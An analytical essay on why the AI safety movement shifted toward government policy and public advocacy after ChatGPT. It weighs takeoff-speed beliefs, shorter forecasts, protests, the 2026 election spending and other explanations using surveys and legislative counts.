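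On the other reading, MIRI changed its strategy in response to events that gradual progress produced. Christiano had expected weaker AI to change the world before dangerous AI arrived. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so, and the reaction from the public and politicians drew MIRI into politics. Yudkowsky had made much the same arguments for two decades before they came up at the White House, so the products probably did more than the arguments to make people receptive, although Hinton and Bengio also helped.

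The second reading fits MIRI's stated reasons well, but it supports only part of the gradualist view. Language models disproved the prediction that little would be visible before takeoff, but left open whether takeoff would be fast. MIRI's researchers could expect AGI in about nine years and superintelligence a few weeks later, and still have most of a decade to persuade alarmed governments. Almost all of the time to respond would then come before takeoff. Policy work can therefore make sense to people who expect a fast takeoff, if something frightens the public early enough.

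## From avoiding the public to mass advocacy

Most of the AI safety movement, including MIRI, was late to take its case to the public. Until about 2022, its members advised officials and wrote for one another, but few asked voters for help or openly called for slower AI development. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace described a "quasi-taboo" on even discussing a slowdown. She wrote that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

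### Why the movement kept quiet

Many people feared that a slowdown would hand the lead to someone worse, such as a Chinese company or a reckless American one. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Under these rules alone, building is always the better choice. But that can change if building by either player carries some chance that both lose all ten units. Grace worked out the 50 percent case, and the other rows follow from her payoffs.

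| Chance that building destroys everyone | Payoff from building if the rival holds back (holding back gives 0) | Payoff from building if the rival builds (holding back gives −10) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | Hold back |

Two players can therefore both hold back without a treaty once the risk exceeds 45 percent. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey Grace cites put the risk of AI destroying humanity at only 5 to 10 percent, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But in this game, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means losing 100 units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. Grace stressed that her numbers were invented and claimed only that the fear of a race does not settle the question. One reader replied that she had underestimated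 how much policymakers hoped to gain from AI and how much governments feared each other. That may be true, but these hopes and fears can change, which is a reason to talk to people about the danger.

Others thought worldwide coordination was hopeless because they imagined a treaty that every country would be tempted to break. Grace pointed out that people also coordinate through stigma, through similar laws in different countries, or because everyone can see that something would hurt them, which is why nobody needs a treaty against eating sand. A reader objected that each slightly better AI usually turns out well, that nobody knows which improvement will be the fatal one, and that stopping achieves little if 99 laboratories stop and one carries on. This is a strong objection to relying on goodwill, and a good reason to prefer agreements that inspectors can enforce by controlling chips.

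Friendship also mattered, because many people in AI safety knew staff at the leading laboratories and some had gone to work there. They described campaigning against the laboratories as "defecting". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Grace found it odd to call the arrangement cooperation when one side took the risks and the other kept quiet. She also noted that many AI researchers were worried themselves. Years of public campaigning did not unite the laboratories' staff against a slowdown. In September 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees called for a possible slowdown, which suggests that she was right.

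In the comments on Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), one reader blamed the libertarian leanings of the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the movement lived, for the assumption that governments would do nothing. Barnett said he broadly shared those leanings but thought that someone who distrusts governments should expect them to regulate a frightening new technology by default, and to do it clumsily. Yudkowsky himself had complained about excessively cautious regulators.

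The same reader criticised the influence of Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which warns that people reason badly about politics. Another reader defended the essay, which calls politics important and mainly advises against using it to practise rationality or needlessly attacking a political party. The critic replied that many people had still treated the essay as a rule to ignore politics altogether. A third reader thought AI safety had been a surprising exception because it had attracted political attention without becoming partisan, which was a fair description in 2023.

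Finally, many people assumed that only an intellectual elite could follow the argument for AI risk. Grace had found AI risk easy to discuss with strangers, including a make-up artist who ranted about the dangers of advanced AI and a driver in Santiago who agreed excitedly. These are only anecdotes, but later polls also found widespread worry. A researcher who left MIRI around 2017 said he had made the same point since then and met resistance. Another reader called the accusation of elitism unfair, because the field of AI governance assumes that outsiders can recognise the risk. Both could be right, since governance researchers mostly addressed officials and other experts.

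### Which reasons depend on takeoff speed

A reader of Barnett's post called fast takeoff a "load bearing assumption" behind the neglect of governments and thought it was not holding up well. But expecting a gradual takeoff affects some of the other reasons for that neglect more than others.

| Reason for avoiding the public | Effect of expecting a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|
| Fear of an arms race | Weakens it somewhat: a short lead is less likely to be decisive, though rivals have longer to compete |
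| Belief that coordination is hopeless | Weakens it: countries have more time and more evidence |
| Friendships with laboratory staff | None |
| Distrust of government | Little: slow officials have longer to act, but incompetent ones may still write bad laws |
| Fear that the issue will become partisan | Strengthens it: parties have years to take opposite sides |
| Belief that ordinary people cannot be persuaded | Weakens it if earlier AI systems alarm people |

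Coming to expect a gradual takeoff in 2018 would not have removed other reasons to avoid public advocacy, such as having friends at DeepMind or doubting Congress. People who expected a fast takeoff could also lose those inhibitions for other reasons, as Yudkowsky did. The visibility of AI progress matters most for persuasion. According to one of Grace's readers, President Obama asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* near the end of his presidency and concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. That conclusion would have been harder for an official to defend after seeing capable AI.

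### Letters, statements and protest groups

Grace's essay probably helped weaken the taboo. A reader who later reread it recalled a large shift around the time she published it, when he and many others began trying to slow AI down. He had hesitated over an early draft and still had misgivings, because some of the campaigning that followed seemed to him more rhetorical than honest. Grace had been discussing the idea for months before ChatGPT appeared, so at least some people were reconsidering it before the public took an interest.

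The first mass appeal was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July, but the letter helped make a pause a respectable subject of debate.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It is 22 words long and proposes no policy, which helps explain why heads of companies that had ignored the pause letter signed it.

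In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, and the early supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. That breadth is evidence against the fear that AI safety would immediately become partisan. But signing takes little effort, so signatures are a poor measure of how many people would vote or march for the cause.

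Protest groups ask more of their supporters. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, and the group held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. It campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and now has branches in several countries. Members of Stop AI, a more confrontational American group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office and accepted arrest.

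By autumn 2026 protests were frequent, though most were small:

- 17 September: about two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- 20 October: activists in 50 American cities and on college campuses took part in a walkout for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.
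- 1 November: about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin to demand an international agreement, by the organisers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). The German branch had 15 local groups.
- 14 November: campaigners planned marches in Paris, San Francisco, New York and Washington, four days before Trump was due in China. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* gives the Paris route as running from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reported a protest outside OpenAI that weekend.
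- 21 November: PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to what it called its largest rally so far, as reported by Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
- 5 December: hundreds marched through London to Downing Street with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK.

A thousand people is a lot for a movement that once avoided the public, but organisers of the September 2019 climate strikes counted millions. The newer protests also include people with different concerns. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Mills reports that energy use was a major theme in London. Such alliances bring in far more people than extinction risk has alone. But cleaner data centres could satisfy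 their members, who may then have little reason to support a limit on superintelligence.

One of Grace's readers had foreseen this problem, arguing that a movement against discrimination or privacy violations would push for remedies to those harms rather than for limits on the size of AI models. Another reader disagreed, because some privacy campaigners already opposed large-scale AI. A freeze would serve both groups, so the alliance may last as long as nobody offers either group a narrower deal.

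### Whether mass advocacy does harm

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made the best-known case against campaigning for a pause, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would hurt alignment research, because researchers need capable models to test their ideas on, and that it would push AI development underground or into countries with looser rules. She also argued that a compute overhang would build up during the pause, so companies could make a sudden leap when it ended.

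Belrose opposed a pause partly because she thought takeoff would be gradual by default and that a pause might make it faster. Expecting a gradual takeoff can therefore lead someone to oppose mass advocacy as well as to support it.

The size of the leap would depend on what companies do during the pause. If they kept their training budgets constant for five years, cheaper chips would let them use four to six times as much compute afterwards, which is little compared with the 10,000-fold gap in Davidson's model. But if they kept accumulating chips fast enough for the largest possible training run to grow 4.5-fold a year, the increase over five years would be about 1,800-fold. Even at that rate, a six-month pause would only about double the largest possible run. Belrose's objection is therefore serious for a long pause that doesn't limit chip stocks, but weak for a short pause or an agreement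 that also limits chips.

Her point about research is harder to answer. Much of the earlier alignment work, done before there were capable systems to study, turned out to be of little use, and MIRI's own programme failed. But during a pause researchers would still have the existing models to study, and they are far from having solved the problems with those. Her warning about other countries is a convincing objection to a pause by the United States alone, and is the main reason many pause advocates want an international one.

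Critics also worry that campaigning will lose the movement access and trust. An adviser whose colleagues are picketing a laboratory may find it harder to get a meeting there. Grace replied that the campaigners need not come from the AI safety community, since other people have just as much at stake and can campaign without endangering the community's friendships. Quiet work may also have made the public campaigns possible. Two readers of Barnett's post thought that years of effort by institutes such as CSET had made worry about AI credible, which allowed scientists like Hinton and Bengio to look into the arguments and speak openly. On this view, a movement benefits from having both insiders and protesters, as long as officials can tell them apart.

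The remaining worry is that public pressure produces bad laws, which is why Barnett preferred expert policymaking. Grace was less concerned. She argued that people need to understand something to speed it up, whereas even ignorant regulation usually slows things down. One of her readers countered that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million might bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from scale to better algorithms. Algorithms have since improved so quickly that this no longer seems far-fetched.

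How much a bad law matters also depends on what would happen without it, so people with different forecasts often disagree about advocacy. As a reader of Barnett's post pointed out, someone who expects disaster within a few years loses little if a law backfires. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and AGI is further away has more to lose, because the law itself may be the greater danger.

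### Industry money and the 2026 elections

Once AI safety became a public cause, parts of the industry organised against it. In August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network began with about $100 million and wanted light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them.

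The model came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward allies and defeat critics (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A few months later, a rival network, Public First, appeared to support stronger safeguards. Its donors included Amodei, who gave $1 million. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated non-profit, though Sledge notes that the company did not allow the money to be spent on elections. The fight was therefore partly between AI companies. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in total, including $44.4 million by groups favouring stronger rules. Another tracker, cited by Stan, put the total at $79 million.

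The most expensive contest was a June Democratic primary for Congress in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy, 42 percent of their primary spending. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation. In California, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

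After the primaries, the AI industry became more cautious about political spending. Sledge found that just before the November election, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers attributed this to public anger over data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to help Darline Graham, a Republican, win a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

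These defeats follow party lines more closely than public opinion on AI. Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The table counts the main general election races that Gage lists.

| Group and its position on AI rules | Candidates backed | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stronger rules | Democrats | 4 | 0 |
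| Public First, for stronger rules | Republicans | 1 | 4 |
| Leading the Future, for light rules | Republicans in competitive races | 0 | 3 |
| Alliance for a Better Future, for light rules | Republicans for the Senate | 0 | 3 |

In Florida's 25th district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. That result would be hard to explain if voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed that all 11 of their targets lost. One senator was on both lists, so the targets were ten people, most of them Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly. Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the national swing are hard to separate. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed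 by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning, but that count doesn't separate the two effects either.

The votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion because the ballot measures carried no party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures, though these restricted only local building. Politicians had noticed the mood too, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

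The election also revived the fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue. Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but most of the winners it helped were Democrats. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. That could help to pass bills in the new Congress, but Trump can veto them until January 2029. A cause tied to one party can also lose its gains when that party loses power. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

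## Shorter timelines, visible language models and other explanations

Belief in a gradual takeoff does not seem to have caused the turn to governance, because the turn came years after people adopted the belief, and those who held it most firmly did not lead it. Christiano set out his test in 2018, but the large shift came in 2023. He kept doing technical research until April 2024, when he joined the US AI Safety Institute, five months after the government had announced it. Shlegeris used the same forecast to choose topics for technical research. MIRI, which still expects a fast takeoff, campaigns for a worldwide halt.

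Many governance workers ask for institutions that can adapt as AI improves. Expecting a gradual takeoff is a reason to want such institutions, but so is not knowing what AI will do next, even for someone with no view on takeoff.

Belief in gradual takeoff had little effect for five years, so it cannot by itself explain the change in 2023. By then forecasts put advanced AI sooner, millions of people were using language models, MIRI had lost hope in its research, and officials were asking for advice. The United States and China were also competing more openly in AI.

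### How forecasts of advanced AI moved

If shorter timelines caused the turn, it should have followed the largest changes in forecasts. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one, shows when those changes came. In mid-2023, its forecast for a weak form of AGI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its forecast in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the forecasts from a month before ChatGPT's release, and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives those from four months after it.

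| Date of the Metaculus forecast | Weak AGI | AGI, by a stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |

The forecast date for weak AGI moved 23 years closer before ChatGPT and only about two years closer in the months after it. Under the stricter definition, the date moved 39 years closer, about 30 of them before ChatGPT. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. People who followed AI risk closely had shortened their timelines by decades while most of them were still avoiding public outreach.

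AI researchers shortened their timelines later. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In a 2016 survey, the date for a 50 percent chance of a similar milestone was about 2061, so the forecast hardly changed for six years and then moved sharply earlier within 14 months. AI Impacts estimated that the dates moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the 2022 survey on only two, so some of the change may come from a different mix of respondents.

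Shorter timelines therefore explain why the movement gained new allies better than they explain why its own strategy changed. Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Scientists like him revised their forecasts mainly because of language models, however, so visible AI won them over partly by shortening their timelines.

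A defender of the timelines explanation could reply that people respond to the number of years left, not to the size of the revision. The stricter Metaculus forecast left about 17 years in October 2022 and ten by March 2023. Someone with ten years left may be less willing to put off lobbying until the technology is clearer than someone with 17. Leong found the March figures concerning and wondered whether they were the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come. The reply about years left is plausible, but it requires that people reacted strongly when the forecast shortened by seven years after reacting weakly when it shortened by more than thirty.

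### Why shorter timelines cut both ways

Shorter timelines make action more urgent, but they also leave less time to pass a law. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next N years, a law takes three years to pass, and a company can adopt a new safety rule in six months. Three years is roughly the time from ChatGPT's release to the passage of SB 53. The last column is for a takeoff gradual enough that outside action can still help until two years after AGI arrives.

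| AGI arrives within | Company rule comes before AGI | Law comes before AGI | Law comes in time if takeoff allows two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 years | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 years | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 years | 83% | 0% | 67% |

If timelines are short, a fast takeoff favors working inside companies or asking for something immediate, such as a halt, while a gradual takeoff makes legislation worth trying again. Belief in a gradual takeoff may therefore have kept legislation attractive as timelines shrank, even if that belief alone didn't start the turn to governments. Unusually rapid change could also shorten the three years. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* expected such change to provoke a greater backlash than new technologies normally do.

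*The longtermist AI governance landscape* argues that slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is coming soon, but that governance should probably have lower priority if transformative AI is very far off. It also gives a reason to start early despite the uncertainty. It uses Muehlhauser's term "crunch time" for the 1 to 20 years in which people may make the most important decisions, and warns against waiting until then to learn how policy works.

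People who write about leverage ask which arrival date for advanced AI gives a person the best chance of changing the outcome. One person can make more difference if it arrives soon, because few others will have time to help. If it arrives later, the field has time to grow, and at 20 percent a year, 100 people become about 430 in eight years. But governments and other funders will also have joined in by then, so each person may add less.

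The value of avoiding catastrophe can also depend on when AI arrives. Suppose a world that avoids catastrophe would be a third better if AI came in 2035 instead of 2027, because institutions had more time to prepare. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.33 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. An experienced adviser who can start today may well manage that, but a funder may not, because new organisations need years to hire people and spend money well. Short timelines therefore favour moving people who already have expertise over training beginners.

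What people asked for in 2023 partly fits short timelines. The pause letter asked governments to step in only if laboratories refused to stop. That July, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. But advocates also supported slow legislation in Brussels and Sacramento, and GovAI more than doubled its intake of fellows in 2025. People who were sure AGI would arrive within three years would have had little reason to do either.

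### ChatGPT as a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of why governments suddenly act on an issue after years of neglect. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) explains that he separated the problems officials pay attention to from the solutions experts propose, because the two can develop independently. His first example was the health maintenance organisation, an American form of health insurance. In the early 1970s several remedies for the health system were circulating in Congress and none seemed to fit, until the head of a policy group promoted competition between private insurers. When a problem, a solution and favourable politics coincide, a "window of opportunity" opens, and people with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

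If ChatGPT opened such a window, attention should have jumped within months, and people with different views of takeoff should have changed strategy at the same time and used existing proposals. Attention did jump. The table uses counts from two reports by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

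| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| US federal regulations related to AI | 16 | 25 |
| Laws mentioning AI passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then to 131 in 2023. If it had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 23 that year. Fewer laws passed in 2023 than in 2022, as one would expect given the long lag between noticing a problem and legislating. American states followed later, passing 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. By a separate count in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and about one in eight of the 2025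 bills became law.

These counts include a lot that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) interviews the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. The bills covered issues such as discrimination by hiring software and subsidies for data centres. Parinandi said legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem, and that states under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws. Legislators were therefore already working on AI before ChatGPT, though on a smaller scale and mostly for reasons other than AI safety.

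*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a LessWrong post, looked for a link between press coverage, Google searches and regulation from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo in 2016 greatly impressed AI researchers, but the author knew of no direct regulatory response to either. Officials seem to have responded more to a product that everyone could try than to progress in AI.

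The post's statistics do not establish causation. According to agenda-setting theory, which *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) traces to McCombs and Shaw, the news media influence which subjects people think about. In the LessWrong data, however, public searches predicted favourable coverage, but not the reverse. The tests could not show whether public attention led to regulation or attention, coverage and regulation all rose together after new products appeared.

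Accounts from Congress support the timing. One former congressional staff member, writing for GWU IDDP (2024), an institute at George Washington University, spent early January 2023 among robots at a consumer electronics fair but was still unprepared for what happened in February. At a House hearing that year, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, opened by saying that applications like ChatGPT had taken the world by storm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

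Existing proposals also shaped what governments did. Biden's order used a compute threshold and reporting requirements, ideas that governance researchers had worked on for years. Under Kingdon's theory, the early research groups therefore contributed to the turn even though they had not started it.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the policy window ChatGPT opened had been too small for the ambitions of safety groups. SB 1047 had failed and left an organised opposition behind, and advocates had lost credibility when the dangers they warned about did not appear quickly. Leicht thought the AI safety institutes were the main success, because they built expertise with little political downside. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister, said two years later that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", according to Olson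 (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*.

Others besides safety advocates had proposals ready. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat ChatGPT's launch as having further concentrated power in the largest technology firms. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while academia's share fell from 26 to 15 percent. Attention stayed high, with 102 witnesses in 2025, but by then it was helping companies more.

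Leicht suggested that advocates might have done better to wait until the dangers were more tangible, and acknowledged that this assumes risks will grow fairly smoothly. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff also expects more chances to influence policy, which can be a reason to wait. The burst of advocacy in 2023 is easier to explain if many people feared they would not get another chance.

### Gradual progress as a belief and as a fact

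ChatGPT is an alternative to belief in gradual takeoff as an explanation for the turn toward governments and public opinion, but it is also the kind of event that gradualists had predicted. The two explanations are easy to confuse because "gradual takeoff" can mean either the expectation that weaker AI will change the world before dangerous AI arrives or the fact that weaker AI did attract hundreds of millions of users first. The expectation can influence only people who hold it, while ChatGPT can also influence senators who have never heard of takeoff and institutes that expect a fast one.

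Two imagined histories help to separate the effect of expecting a gradual takeoff from the effect of ChatGPT's release. If everybody in AI safety had expected a gradual takeoff but OpenAI had never offered its chatbot to the public, the result would have looked much like 2018 to 2022, when GPT-3 was available to developers and impressed specialists, but few politicians took an interest. If everybody had expected a fast takeoff and ChatGPT had appeared as it did, journalists and officials would still have asked questions, and safety researchers would still have had an audience for their answers. MIRI's actual history is close to this second case, since it turned to governments and the public while still expecting a fast takeoff.

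Gradual progress itself therefore probably did much more to turn AI safety strategy toward governments and public opinion than the belief that progress would be gradual. Language models became visible because AI improved through a series of usable systems, so ChatGPT's influence on that turn was also an effect of gradual progress. Gradualists deserve credit for predicting that such systems would draw attention to AI, even if few people changed jobs because of their prediction.

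The belief may also have affected public opinion through OpenAI, which had come to expect gradual progress before it released ChatGPT. If that expectation made the release more likely, it contributed to the public reaction that followed. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the release and did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so this contribution may have been small.

### Rivalry with China, despair, money and invitations

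If rivalry with China drove the turn, we would expect governments to have acted before ChatGPT's release, defence and trade officials to have led, and their measures to have protected a national lead. Governments' behaviour fits much of this. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that they paid little attention to events or indicators pointing to social and ethical problems. National security was the second most common subject for witnesses at congressional AI hearings from 2017 to 2025, with 74 witnesses compared with 113 for general AI governance.

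Governments also had their own domestic concerns. On 25 November 2022, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-made images, voices and video. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* notes that the rules came days before ChatGPT's release.

Rivalry with China helps explain which proposals governments found attractive. Chip controls served both security officials and people worried about takeoff, while a worldwide halt served only the second group. But the rivalry had been growing for years, so it cannot explain why attention jumped in 2023. Nor does it explain why people in AI safety began to campaign for a pause, which many officials opposed because of China.

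If despair over technical alignment caused the shift, pessimists should have turned to governments and the public first, soon after their research failed, and asked for a halt to AI development. MIRI's people were pessimists and did ask for a halt, but its main research programme had failed by 2020, about three years before it made that turn. Despair cannot account for the growth of GovAI and CSET, which had never staked their hopes on solving alignment themselves. It better explains why some demands were so extreme than why so many people joined.

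New money helps to explain how campaigns grew after 2023 more than why they began. If it had caused the turn towards governments and public opinion, it should have come before the turn and gone to the groups that led it. But the largest new funder of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with its parent cryptocurrency exchange less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so many projects on AI risk lost money just before the turn. The Future of Life Institute fits the explanation better, because it received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021 and organised the pause letter in 2023. Even so, an open letter costs little, and the institute had the money for almost two years before it wrote this one.

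Official invitations fit the dates closely. Altman testified before the Senate in May 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings after that. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified at the hearing that Lucas chaired, and MIRI's Bourgon attended a Senate forum later that year. Committees favoured people with credentials and proposals they could use. Invitations do little to explain street protests, whose organisers acted without being invited. Congress sent most of the invitations because of ChatGPT, so they are better seen as part of its effect than as a separate cause.

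### What governance workers reported

Surveys of people in the field could show whether they changed their goals and why, but the best-timed one came slightly too early. In October and November 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The survey asked for their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, how they would feel about funding each of 53 narrower goals, and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Open Philanthropy had commissioned it because uncertainty about strategy was holding the field back.

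The number of goals suggests that the field had many possible solutions but no agreed list when the policy window opened. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request. One of the survey's organisers later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had "majorly changed the landscape" of governance work and opened policy windows, so that parts of the survey already seemed dated. The organiser knew the field well, so this is good testimony for the influence of visible AI, but it is one person's impression.

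In 2023, GovAI surveyed 51 experts. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits and limits on how customers use models. Companies can adopt all of these practices without waiting for a law, so people with short timelines should prefer them. But GovAI asked specifically about such practices and included staff of the companies concerned, so the results do not show that experts preferred them to legislation.

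Neither survey followed the same people over time. The direction of the field would look the same from outside whether half of Rethink Priorities' respondents had come to expect a gradual takeoff before 2022 or none had. To measure the belief's influence, researchers would have to ask the same 229 people when they changed their forecasts and when they changed their work.

### The explanations compared

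The table compares each explanation with when the turn happened, who made it and what they demanded. An asterisk marks a judgement based mainly on participants' own accounts of their motives or forecasts.

| Explanation | When the turn came | Who turned | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in gradual takeoff | Poor: five years late | Poor: MIRI turned without it* | Fair: adaptable institutions, but also patience |
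| Shorter timelines | Mixed: most forecasts on Metaculus moved before 2022 ended, researchers' forecasts afterwards* | Good for scientists such as Hinton*, fair for MIRI* | Mixed: pauses and company rules fit, slow laws do not |
| Visible language models | Good: attention jumped within months | Good: people with opposite views of takeoff turned together | Says little: demands came from earlier ideas |
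| Despair over alignment | Poor: MIRI waited about three years* | Fits MIRI*, not GovAI or CSET | Good for a halt, poor for disclosure laws |
| New money | Poor: a large funder had just collapsed | Fits the Future of Life Institute | Says little |
| Official invitations | Good: they began in spring 2023 | Good for experts, poor for protesters | Good for modest proposals, poor for a halt |
| Rivalry with China | Poor: it began years earlier | Good for officials, poor for campaigners | Good for chip controls, poor for a halt |

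The judgements with asterisks are the easiest to dispute. People may leave out motives they find embarrassing, or remember their forecasts as more consistent than they were. MIRI's account is more reliable than most because it published its reasons within months of the events. Hinton's revised forecast is also believable, since he had just left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely. It shows that his timelines had changed, but not that this change was his only reason for speaking.

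The explanation based on visible language models fits the evidence best, partly because it predicts so little about demands that the evidence on them could hardly count against it. Official invitations and the scientists' shorter timelines also explain the timing, but visible language models helped cause both. Counting all three as independent causes would therefore credit ChatGPT three times for the same effect.
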